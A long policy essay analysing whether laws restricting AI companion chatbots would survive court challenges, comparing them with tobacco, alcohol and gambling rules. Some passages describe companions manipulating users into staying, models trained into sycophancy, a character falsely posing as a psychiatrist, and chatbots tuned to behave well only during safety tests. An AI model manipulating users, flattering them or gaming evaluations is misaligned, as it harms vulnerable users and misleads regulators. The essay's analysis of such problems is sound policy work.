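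## Which of these restrictions survive in court?

American judges have struck down many limits on advertising legal products, but they object much less to rules on how a product works or who sells it. Canadian and European judges accept broader limits if the government can justify them. For chatbots, the central question in American courts is whether a reply counts as speech or as part of a product, and judges have only begun to answer it.

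### If a state can ban casinos, can it ban their adverts?

Grudging toleration seems to have a simple legal defence, which lawyers call the greater-includes-the-lesser argument. If a state may ban a product, it should also be free to do something milder, such as allowing the product but banning its advertising.

The argument succeeded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Posadas de Puerto Rico Assoc. v. Tourism Co* (1986). Puerto Rico had legalised casinos to attract tourists but banned them from advertising to its own residents. Five of the nine justices upheld the ban. Berman, in *Commercial Speech and the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine*, points out that the majority seem to have offered the argument as an alternative ground, after finding that the ban passed the usual test for advertising rules. The majority also gave the practical reason that, if the casinos won, the legislature might stop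 residents from gambling in them, which would make the right to advertise worthless.

Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned this reasoning in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996). Rhode Island had banned shops from advertising alcohol prices, and all nine justices voted to strike down the ban. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that banning speech can be "far more intrusive than banning conduct". He gave the example of a town that bans bicycle lessons, which may restrict freedom more than one that bans cycling. He also thought advertising bans let a government avoid scrutiny, because voters are less likely to notice missing information than a tax on alcohol. Only four justices backed this part of the opinion, though Stevens wrote that the whole court now seemed to agree that the *Posadas* argument was unpersuasive.

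Stevens refused to make an exception for vices, since a legislature could apply that label to almost any risky product. He added that a state can't make a shop give up its right to advertise in return for a licence. This gives supply limits a legal advantage, because a state that runs its own liquor shops can choose not to advertise but would have to justify a ban on advertising by private shops it licenses.

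The old argument still has some force where a product remains partly illegal. In 2024, a federal appeals court let Mississippi ban adverts for medical cannabis, which the state had legalised, because federal law still prohibited the drug.

The argument might fail for chatbots even if the Supreme Court revived it. The *Posadas* majority accepted that it didn't apply to contraceptives or abortion, because the Constitution then prevented states from banning those. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a state has no general power to ban them, so it can't use such a power to justify restricting them.

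### The Central Hudson test

In American law, commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction. States may restrict it more easily than other speech, but their restrictions must pass a four-part test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on adverts encouraging electricity use.

A judge first checks that the advert concerns a lawful activity and isn't misleading, because otherwise the Constitution doesn't protect it. The government must then have a substantial interest, such as public health, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Most cases are decided on the last two requirements.

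| Restriction | Does it directly advance the aim? | Is it narrow enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico's ban on casino adverts aimed at residents (1986) | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices (1996) | No, in Stevens's opinion | No | Struck down |
| Massachusetts's ban on outdoor cigar and smokeless tobacco adverts near schools and playgrounds (2001) | Yes | No | Struck down |
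| Massachusetts's ban on low-placed indoor adverts for the same products (2001) | No | No | Struck down |

Rhode Island lost partly because it couldn't show how much its advertising ban reduced drinking by keeping prices high. The evidence suggested that slightly higher prices would not deter heavy drinkers, and that alcoholics might cut back on other necessities instead. Stevens also listed ways to discourage drinking without restricting speech, including taxes, minimum prices, purchase limits, and education. Most of these restrict the buyer, so American law makes it easier to burden drinkers than to stop sellers from encouraging them, which is roughly the opposite of what Kleiman wanted.

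In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Thomas F. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The justices accepted that seeing fewer adverts would reduce underage tobacco use. But by the companies' estimate, the ban would have covered 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The court held that this restricted too much communication with adults, who could legally buy the products.

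The court struck down a rule against indoor adverts less than five feet from the floor, because some children are taller than five feet and shorter children can look up. But it upheld a requirement to keep tobacco behind the counter, because that requirement restricted how people got the product and left shops other ways to communicate with customers.

This case law makes it hard for American states to act on Saffer and Chaloupka's finding that only comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking. A state that bans a few kinds of advertising may be unable to show that the ban works, but a ban on nearly all kinds would probably restrict more speech than the courts allow.

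Some American limits on tobacco marketing have survived. Courts upheld the 1971 ban on broadcast advertising before the Supreme Court began protecting commercial speech in 1976. In 1998, the big cigarette companies accepted further limits to settle lawsuits by more than 40 states. Companies can agree in a settlement to restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose.

Exceptions also make a ban harder to defend in court. In 1999, the Supreme Court ruled that a federal ban on broadcasting casino adverts could not be applied to private casinos in states where casino gambling was legal. Haydel (2009) explains that the law restricted truthful speech about a lawful activity, and was inconsistent because it allowed adverts for some kinds of gambling but not others.

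### Canada's second attempt

Canada's constitution also protects advertising, but the government can limit that right if it shows that the limit is reasonable. To do so, it must have an important aim, use means rationally connected to that aim, restrict the right as little as reasonably possible, and not do more harm than good.

The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's first tobacco advertising ban in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995). The 1988 law banned almost all tobacco advertising and required health warnings that weren't attributed to the government. The court held, five to four, that the government hadn't shown that a partial ban or attributed warnings would be less effective. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *tobacco advertising ban unconstitutional*, the ruling left federal tobacco policy "in tatters".

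Parliament replaced the law in 1997. Companies could now advertise information about their products and the qualities of their brands, but only in mail to named adults, in publications with at least 85% adult readers, or on signs in places that young people don't frequent. They still couldn't appeal to young people, sponsor events, or associate tobacco with an attractive way of life. Health warnings grew from 33% to 50% of the packet's main surfaces.

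All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this version in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007). The law was narrower, and the government brought much more evidence this time. The trial judge had found that about 80% of smokers wanted to quit but couldn't, and that smoking rates in Canada had fallen between 1985 and 2000 in every age group except 15- to 19-year-olds. By 2007, Canada had also joined the WHO's tobacco control treaty.

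When Parliament legalised cannabis, it reused the tobacco law's definition of lifestyle advertising, which the court had already upheld.

### Monopolies under EU law

A state monopoly keeps out sellers from other European Union countries, so it conflicts with the EU's rules on free trade. The EU's Court of Justice allows gambling monopolies that protect people from harm, but a government must pursue that aim consistently. In *Gambelli* (2003), the court held that a state can't justify excluding foreign bookmakers as a way to reduce gambling while encouraging its citizens to gamble to raise money for the treasury.

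The Court of Justice applied this rule to Germany in 2010. German states had a monopoly on sports betting and lotteries, which they advertised heavily, while private companies were free to expand slot machines, a more addictive product. The court held that German judges could reasonably conclude that the monopoly wasn't really meant to prevent addiction. A monopoly may advertise only as much as it needs to draw people away from illegal sites, a standard American state lotteries would have trouble meeting.

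Norway isn't in the EU but follows most of its market rules. In March 2007, the court that oversees those rules for Norway upheld the country's plan for a state monopoly on slot machines. Norway banned privately run machines less than four months later.

The main case on alcohol is *Franzén* (1997). Harry Franzén, a Swedish grocer, had deliberately sold wine without a licence and argued that Systembolaget's monopoly broke EU law. The Court of Justice upheld the monopoly because Systembolaget chose and promoted drinks by the same criteria wherever they came from. But it rejected Sweden's import licences, which made foreign drinks more expensive to import. The new right of small Swedish producers to sell to visitors could therefore be challenged in court, since a vineyard in France can't use it to reach customers in Sweden.

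### Is an addictive feed speech?

American courts have considered social media for longer than chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards. It left open whether the same protection applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". An AI companion trained only to keep people talking would work much like such an algorithm.

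California's SB 976, also from 2024, bars platforms from using information about minors to personalise their feeds unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, sued to block the law, which Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided ‘Social Media Addiction’* (2024) called "obviously unconstitutional".

The courts mostly disagreed with Techdirt. In December 2024, a federal judge refused to block the limits on feeds. He did block the limits on notifications at night and during school hours, because the law let other apps send equally distracting ones. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also left the feed limits in place. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't settle the question for all its members at once.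 But it blocked a requirement to hide the number of "likes" on posts by default, because this restricted particular content. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases.

California has since gone further with a law banning "addictive" features such as personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, also signed a replacement for the state's children's design code, after the Ninth Circuit had ruled against the old code's requirement that companies assess their products' risks to children. The ruling is a warning for anyone drafting rules on AI companions, because judges may treat a duty to write a report about harmful content as compelled speech.

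States have had other successes with laws limited to children. In June 2026, another federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise that court for relying on frightening stories and ignoring evidence that social media's effects are more complicated. They connect the ruling to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. Neither decision does much to help states restrict what adults can use.

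### Garcia and the social media verdicts

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's replies were protected speech.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a defective product, as long as her complaint was about its design and not about ideas expressed in the conversations. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

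This was one trial judge's decision on whether a case could go ahead, so it doesn't bind other courts. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before a higher court could rule on the question.

Juries have held social media companies responsible for how they designed and described their products. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Meta said it would appeal the first verdict, and Google said it would appeal the second.

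The Los Angeles case matters more for AI companions because the jury blamed the design, while the New Mexico case concerned deception, which the Constitution doesn't protect. An appeals court could still decide that the designs in the Los Angeles case were protected expression. If the verdict stands, it could give companies a strong reason to settle, as the cigarette companies did. According to JCOTS, more than 1,400 school districts have sued social media companies over their designs.

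States are also using older laws against chatbot companies. According to JCOTS, Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over design features that the state says hook children. In May, Pennsylvania sued the company over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Pennsylvania probably has the easier case, since a state can prohibit false claims of medical qualifications without deciding how engaging a chatbot may be.

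### Limiting time or training instead of words

Suppose a state bans AI companion sessions longer than an hour, training that rewards longer conversations, and flattery by the chatbot. An inspector can check the first rule by timing sessions and the second by reading the company's records. To enforce the third, the inspector has to read what the chatbot said and decide whether it was flattery.

This difference matters because American judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Laws that restrict speech without regard to content face an easier test, and laws that restrict only conduct raise no free-speech problem. JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features rather than content. On this reasoning, New York's ban on flattering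 minors is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than California's time limit.

Another advantage of the training rule is that it would leave the chatbot free to discuss anything. Chai's scoring model predicted whether users would keep talking, whatever the reply was about, and the rule would ban using that prediction as a reward.

Opponents answer that time limits can restrict speech as much as censorship can. A law that let adults read novels for only an hour a day would be an unacceptable restriction on reading, even though it mentioned no particular book. They can also compare the training rule to forbidding a newspaper editor to look at sales figures. Editors choose stories partly to keep people reading, and newspapers still have free-speech protection.

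A user's right to receive speech might not depend on whether the chatbot has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign governments that sent the mail. A user who wants to talk to her AI companion until 2 a.m. could make a similar claim.

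This is a serious objection to a hard time limit for adults. It is weaker against a default limit that an adult can switch off, although *Lamont* shows that even having to ask can be too great a burden. The training rule is easier to defend because it lets her talk for as long as she likes and restricts only how the company tunes the replies. But a judge who sees that tuning as an editorial choice could still strike the rule down.

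Evidence may matter as much as the wording of the law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because most of the research showed only correlation. Much of the research on companions has the same weakness. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable average harm from a warmer chatbot after a month. Even under the easier test, a state must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it.

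In August 2026, JCOTS considered it too early to say whether anyone would challenge state chatbot laws on these grounds. Most of the main duties in those laws have not yet taken effect.

### Warnings and paid persuasion

American courts can block even mandatory warnings, because they compel companies to speak. On 13 November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reports that the warnings concern addictive features. NetChoice objects that websites would have to display messages written by the state, according to Foster (2026) in *NetChoice Sues New York*. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

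The notices that companion laws require should be more likely to survive in court. American courts are more willing to let states require businesses to disclose plain, undisputed facts, such as "this is a chatbot," than claims that are still disputed, such as "this chatbot may damage your mental health."

The same principle applies to paid persuasion. A sponsored recommendation that a chatbot presents as impartial is misleading, so it would probably fail the first part of the *Central Hudson* test and get no protection. A "sponsored" label states a fact. But a ban on clearly labelled recommendations would have to pass the whole test, and a judge would ask why the label wasn't enough. The state could cite the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues in reply, but only for cheap purchases.

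A ban on using chatbot conversations to target adverts faces a different obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of each doctor's prescriptions to target their sales pitches without the doctor's consent. The law let others use the same records for other purposes, so the court saw it as an attempt to silence particular speakers. A state would be better off restricting almost every use of what people confide to a chatbot, as medical privacy laws do for patients' records, than singling out advertising.

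### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override a state law even if the state law survives every free-speech challenge, which lawyers call preemption. In *Lorillard*, the court held that federal law already barred Massachusetts from imposing its advertising rules on cigarettes, so the free-speech ruling covered only cigars and smokeless tobacco. Congress had required health warnings, banned broadcast adverts, and stopped the states from adding their own health-based restrictions on cigarette advertising. In 2009, it restored some of the states' power to impose such restrictions.

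Congress could do the same for chatbots. JCOTS describes a House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, that would require chatbots to tell minors they aren't human and to suggest a break after three hours. The bill would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters. If passed, it could replace California's two-hour daily limit with a reminder that a child can ignore, depending on how judges read "the same matters".

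So far, Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House has since passed the KIDS Act, which would require similar notices and break reminders for minors, but as of August 2026 Congress had not enacted a federal chatbot law.

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the Justice Department still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

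The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child safety protections. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exemption. Legislators thus have reason to protect children first because of both the politics of preemption and the case law on free speech, which helps explain why the new companion laws give adults so little protection.

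## Which of the older designs could work for AI companions?

Older rules work best for AI companions when an inspector can check them without reading private conversations and when they take away little that users want. Spending caps and bans on random rewards come closest to meeting both conditions. Time caps are just as easy to check, but they cut off good conversations along with bad ones. Advertising bans would miss most of the ways a companion promotes itself, and a state monopoly would lose customers to foreign apps. Banning companies from choosing between versions of a companion by how long they keep people talking would fit the problem best, but older regulation provides hardly any evidence for such a ban.

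### How companions differ from cigarettes and slot machines

A regulator can cap nicotine or gambling stakes because the amount helps predict the harm. Time spent with an AI companion predicts harm much less well, because one person may spend an hour practising Spanish, another rehearsing a difficult phone call to her sister, and a third being told that he is right to suspect his neighbours.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that alcohol and tobacco harm children whatever the brand, because every brand contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. It wants lawmakers to stop calling chatbots addictive. Research hasn't established a chatbot addiction, so ITIF has a point about the word. But slot machines also differ from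 one another and contain no dangerous compounds, and psychiatrists still recognise gambling disorder. Lawmakers have good reason not to treat every hour of chatbot use alike, since chatbots vary, but that variety doesn't justify leaving their design unregulated.

A companion also changes with each user. Laboratories can test a slot game by playing it millions of times because everyone gets the same game, but a companion that has heard six months of confidences may behave in ways that tests on a new account would not reveal. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, describes a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT took less than two minutes to explain how to self-harm and 65 minutes to produce a detailed suicide plan, so a ten-minute inspection would have found only the first problem.

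Restrictions can also take away something people depend on. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users mourned as if they had lost a partner, and the company reversed the change. Smokers may dislike losing menthol, but they don't grieve for it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) recommends introducing restrictions gradually and with notice, which companion companies have often failed to do.

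Finally, people can run a companion without a company. The developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with a good enough computer can download one and run it at home. A rule on sellers doesn't cover people who do this, but nobody profits when they stay up late talking to the companion, so the main argument for restricting sellers doesn't apply either. They are in much the same position as the friends gambling at home in Mill's example.

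The harder case is a small foreign company that sells access to such a model. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) suggests making Apple and Google remove illegal companions from their American app stores, and restricting payments, as the United States has done with online gambling. Australia also regulates further up the supply chain. According to Fraser and colleagues, its online safety code makes sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, require their customers to follow the code. The code covers harmful content, but a government could enforce other rules the same way. A website that takes cryptocurrency would still be hard to stop.

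### Four questions about each design

For each older design, the table shows whether an inspector could detect a breach, whether the rule preserves what users value, how a seller or user would evade it, and how strong the evidence from its earlier use is.

| Design | Visible breach? | Spares what users value? | Easiest way round it | Older evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advertising companions | Yes | Yes | Promotion within conversations | Moderate, mainly on new users |
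| Time cap | Yes, in session logs | No | A second app or account | Weak for time limits alone |
| Spending cap | Yes, in payment records | Mostly | A second app or account | Promising if compulsory |
| Ban on particular features | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature | A similar feature the law doesn't name | Mixed |
| Ban on optimizing for engagement | Only in company records | Mostly | Another measure that tracks engagement | Almost none |
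| Public or non-profit supply | Yes | Yes, if the product is good | Foreign apps | Good for alcohol, poor online |
| Levy on revenue | Yes | Yes | Moving the revenue abroad | Good only for taxes that raise prices |

### Advertising bans

A ban on billboards for AI girlfriends would be easy to enforce and would barely burden users. It might keep some people from starting, as tobacco advertising bans seem to do. But it wouldn't affect the many people who never decide to get a companion. Goutbeek notes that they often begin by using a chatbot for work, come to trust it, and gradually tell it more.

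An AI companion's conversation also advertises the app. WHO's tobacco treaty defines advertising to include commercial communication whose "likely effect" is to promote the product, and by that test a character's message "I missed you today" is an advert. A comprehensive advertising ban would therefore have to regulate conversation, and a partial ban that exempted it would leave the most persuasive channel open.

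Messages sent while the app is closed are a better target. They work like a bookmaker's text offering a free bet, and an inspector can check for them by opening an account and leaving the app closed for a week. Banning them would not restrict conversations in the app.

Goutbeek wants to restrict a different kind of advertising, the adverts that companies sell inside chatbots. A provider could carry adverts only if it showed that its product doesn't simulate empathy or respond to therapeutic concerns. Goutbeek argues that subscriptions give companies better incentives, though a company that relies on them still needs people to use the app often enough to renew.

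Almost every general assistant simulates some empathy, so the rule could end adverts in free chatbots altogether. ITIF objects that losing advertising revenue would hurt poorer households most. Goutbeek replies that if AI therapy works, it belongs in the health system, and if it doesn't, nobody loses much. This leaves out the many people who have no illness to treat but get some comfort from a free chatbot.

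### Time and spending caps

ITIF calls government time caps "a blunt mandate". It argues that they override parents, require companies to check ages, and are easy to evade with a second account or a friend's. It would rather give parents good controls and let them decide.

The point about evasion is strong, because companions have nothing like the card that tracked Norway's gamblers across machines. The case for leaving limits to families is weaker, because few people use limits they have to set up themselves, as Victoria found with its gambling card. California chose a default limit that parents can change, which answers much of ITIF's objection without relying on every parent to find the settings.

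Setting the length of a daily cap is also hard. Goutbeek cites a figure of 93 minutes a day for the average Character.AI user, so a one-hour cap would interrupt many people who are doing fine. A four-hour cap would not help someone who loses three hours of sleep to a companion.

Spending caps avoid most of this. A limit on in-app extras would not change the conversation, and payment records would show whether a company had obeyed it. Apple and Google process many of these payments, so they could apply one monthly limit across all companion apps, much like Norway's card. Outsiders don't know how much the biggest spenders pay, though, so a cap might affect almost nobody. A government should ask for those figures before it sets the cap.

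### Bans on particular features

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to Washington's companion chatbot bill in February 2026. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that the bill did not define terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise", so courts would have to judge tone and intent, and cautious companies would block harmless conversations. It recommends objective, testable requirements and a defence for operators who act in good faith.

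The requirements it praises are a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a protocol for suicidal users, neither of which changes the seller's incentive. But its test is good, and several engagement features pass it. An inspector can see whether an app gives rewards at random, rewards users for logging in every day, or obscures prices with its own currency, and users would lose little if these features were removed.

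Even ITIF has been fairly relaxed about rules on virtual rewards. Its 2025 paper *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* described tackling them as much more reasonable than banning companions for minors. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals. ITIF now prefers parental controls to that bill, but it still accepts that these features exploit children. The clause on unpredictable rewards that California dropped from SB 243 was therefore among the least controversial parts of the bill.

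Flattery is much harder to define. ITIF notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. It also cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when they give bad advice, and concludes that companies should be free to offer them. The same finding could support the opposite conclusion, since people who like bad advice will find it hard to protect themselves from it. But a ban on flattery would still require inspectors to read conversations and make disputable judgments about tone.

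A list of banned features goes out of date quickly. The European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act tries to solve this by combining a general rule with a list. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and that the Commission could add new designs to a blacklist without a new law. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

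Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list. They also note that the proposal bans attempts to get round the new rules and counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This last detail could matter a lot for companions, because EU consumer law protects people from unfair pressure on such decisions. A company that manipulated a user into staying could therefore break the law even if she bought nothing.

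### One goodbye message under three rules

Suppose a company tests a new reply for users who say good night. Half of them get the usual "Sleep well!" The other half get "Sleep well! Oh, there was something I wanted to tell you." Many in the second group ask what it was, and the average session rises from 20 minutes to 23. The company gives the new message to everyone, even though a survey finds that it makes nobody happier.

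| Rule | What it would require | Records that would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the feature | Recognising goodbyes and blocking prohibited replies | Samples of conversations, or scripted goodbyes from test accounts |
| Cap of one hour a day | Ending the conversation after an hour | Session times, linked across a user's accounts and devices |
| Ban on choosing versions by engagement | Keeping the old message unless a permitted measure favours the new one | Test plans, results and release decisions, and the data used to train the model |

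A feature ban works only if its wording covers the message. A ban on guilt and pleading would not cover the new reply, which contains neither. The law could allow one reply to a goodbye, with no question and no new topic. That rule would be easy to test, though it might also forbid "Good luck with the interview tomorrow." An inspector could send 200 scripted goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did. If only 1 in 100 of the companion's replies broke the rule, the inspector would find no violations about 13% of the time, and more often if the violations occurred only with people who had used the companion for months.

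The time cap barely reduces the extra use that the message produces. Someone who chats for 20 minutes a day goes up to 23 and never reaches the cap. Someone who chats for 55 minutes would go up to 63 but is stopped at 60. The company still gains five of the eight extra minutes, so it has no reason to drop the message.

Under the third rule, the company could still run the test, but it couldn't use session length to decide the result. It would have to name another measure beforehand, such as one survey question about whether people felt better for using the app. If it could choose from 20 questions afterwards, it could expect a better result for the new message on one of them by luck. Since users reported no added benefit, the company would have to keep "Sleep well!"

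An auditor could use a company's test records to infer that it was favoring longer sessions, even without an incriminating email. Suppose that in 40 tests over a year, users reported equal benefit from both versions, and the company released the version with longer sessions in 34 of them. If session length had not influenced the choices, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about four times in a million. There might be an innocent explanation, such as fewer crashes, but the company would have to provide it. The method depends on a complete list of tests, so the law would have to make companies keep one.

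Companies often leave the choice to a model, as Chai did with its scoring model. The rule would therefore have to cover what a company trains its models to predict as well as what its managers decide.

People also come back to a product because it is good, so the rule could block some real improvements. Chai's own results suggest that it would block less than one might expect. The company could still have trained its chatbot to avoid replies that users rejected, which brought most of the gain in returning users.

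Companies could also switch to a different measure that causes new problems. When OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings, the resulting model flattered users. A regulator would have to watch which measures companies adopted after the ban, and it has no older example to learn from. The nearest is probably Systembolaget, which gives its shops no sales targets, but running a shop without a target is very different from training a model on millions of conversations.

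*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) proposes a broader ban on "hostile and unfair design" that puts a company's commercial interests ahead of users' autonomy. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a goodbye message is hostile, so a rule about how the company chose the message seems easier to enforce. The paper also proposes that companies carry the burden of proof once there are signs of an unfair practice, which would help with either rule. A sudden 15% jump in session length could be such a sign, and the company would then have to hand over the test.

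### Public and non-profit companions

A state monopoly on AI companions would probably fail for the same reason Finland's online gambling monopoly did, since users could easily download a foreign app. Alcohol monopolies also reduce drinking largely through fewer shops, shorter hours and higher prices, which have no good equivalent in software.

A public or non-profit companion could still be a useful alternative to commercial ones. Open-weight models make it fairly cheap to run, and nobody would earn more when people used it for longer. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, already lets users leave without pressing them to stay.

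Goutbeek would send AI therapy tools through medical approval and the health service. That makes sense for treating depression, but less for everyday conversation. People also might not confide in a chatbot run by their government, and perhaps they shouldn't, because a government could use a trusted companion for persuasion as easily as an advertiser could. An independent charity with a fixed grant would be a safer owner.

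The charity would need the right targets. If its funders judged it by the number of users or hours of conversation, it would soon optimize for engagement as other providers do. It also might not stay a charity. Goutbeek points to OpenAI, which moved from a non-profit to a for-profit structure to attract investment more easily.

### Levies

Since April 2025, Britain has charged gambling companies a levy for research, prevention and treatment. Online operators pay 1.1% of their gross yield. The same rate on the $120 million that companion apps were on track to earn in 2025 would raise about $1.3 million, enough for one or two good trials. It would barely change the companies' incentives, because they would keep 98.9% of any extra revenue they made by having companions pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

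A levy on chat time would change companies' incentives. Suppose an extra hour of chat earns a company 5 cents after computing costs. A charge of 6 cents for each hour a user spends beyond two hours a day would turn that profit into a loss, giving the company a reason to let its heaviest users leave. Unlike a cap, the levy would still allow those users to continue if they wanted to.

But the charge would treat time spent on a Spanish lesson the same as time spent talking to a companion instead of sleeping. A company might also respond by dropping its heaviest users, including people who have nobody else to talk to. Tobacco taxes offer little guidance, because they work mainly by raising the price smokers pay, whereas this charge would work by reducing the company's incentive to encourage use.

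### Should companies have to prove safety first?

Bernstein would treat companions as a public health problem and regulate them more like drugs. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion had working guardrails, didn't foster excessive use and didn't displace human relationships. An agency could recall companions already on sale, often through a remote software update, as carmakers do with vehicles. Companies would also report how people used the product, including for how many hours.

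The best argument for a common rule is that a company that makes its companion less engaging on its own loses users to rivals that don't. Bernstein therefore thinks voluntary restraint can't last. A rule that applies to every company removes this disadvantage.

Approval before sale would be very hard to carry out, though. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier essay by Bernstein, says that approval takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. After a wait that long, hardly anyone would still want the chatbot. The evidence would also be expensive, because a company would have to show that its product doesn't displace friendships over years, and even Kirk and colleagues' large trial covered only a month. Large firms might manage this, but a charity probably couldn't.

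Bernstein also argues that bans on AI companions for minors are really recalls, because the product can return once the company has made it safe. This is a stretch, because a recalled car comes back as the same car with its fault fixed, while a companion that may return only after it stops simulating companionship is a different product. Opponents can fairly call that restriction a ban.

The reporting duty is the most practical part of the framework. Companies already collect this information, as Bernstein points out, so reporting it would cost them little. If they also had to report test results, a regulator could start to answer the questions that researchers can't.

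Goutbeek suggests public ratings for AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, an independent programme that crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but buyers pay attention to its ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Five-star cars also have a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, though differences between their buyers may explain this.

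Ratings like those for car safety should help parents choose. They may help lonely adults less because some people want a companion that begs them to stay, whereas car buyers all want to survive a crash. Companies could also tune their chatbots to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines in emissions tests, so testers would need accounts with months of ordinary conversation.

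### Should the rules cover adults?

Children have the strongest claim to protection, but age is a crude way to decide who needs it. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on circumstances such as isolation and mental health. A man of 50 whose wife has just died may be easier to exploit than a cheerful 17-year-old. The Digital Fairness Act would partly recognise this, because its test of vulnerability includes misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgment.

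Rules that apply to all users, such as a ban on random rewards, also have the advantage of not requiring age checks. That should appeal to critics such as ITIF and the Reason Foundation, which both warn that laws protecting minors push companies into checking everyone's age.

The case against covering adults is that they can decide for themselves, many of them like their companions, and the evidence of average harm is weak. Bernstein accepts that recalls for adults might be narrower, covering, for example, chatbots that encourage suicide. The objections to covering adults are strongest against rules that take away something an adult wants, such as a hard time cap or a ban on warmth, and weak against a ban on guilt-tripping people who say good night. An adult who enjoys a jealous character in a romance could still have one if the law allowed companies to provide it only on request.

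European legislators are considering a weaker version of this. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives endless scrolling as an example. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and the EU's KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of that name, are the first EU legislative proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

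*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that this leaves too much of the work to users, and the record of voluntary gambling limits supports that criticism. Leaving the features off until an adult turns them on would protect more people without banning anything. Companies would then pester users to turn them on, so the law would have to limit how often they could ask.

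Time limits could work for adults in a similar way. A companion could ask each new user, in the afternoon, what time she wants it to stop talking at night, and accept "never" as an answer. If she chose midnight, she couldn't change the limit until the next morning, when she could better judge whether she had wanted the extra hours.
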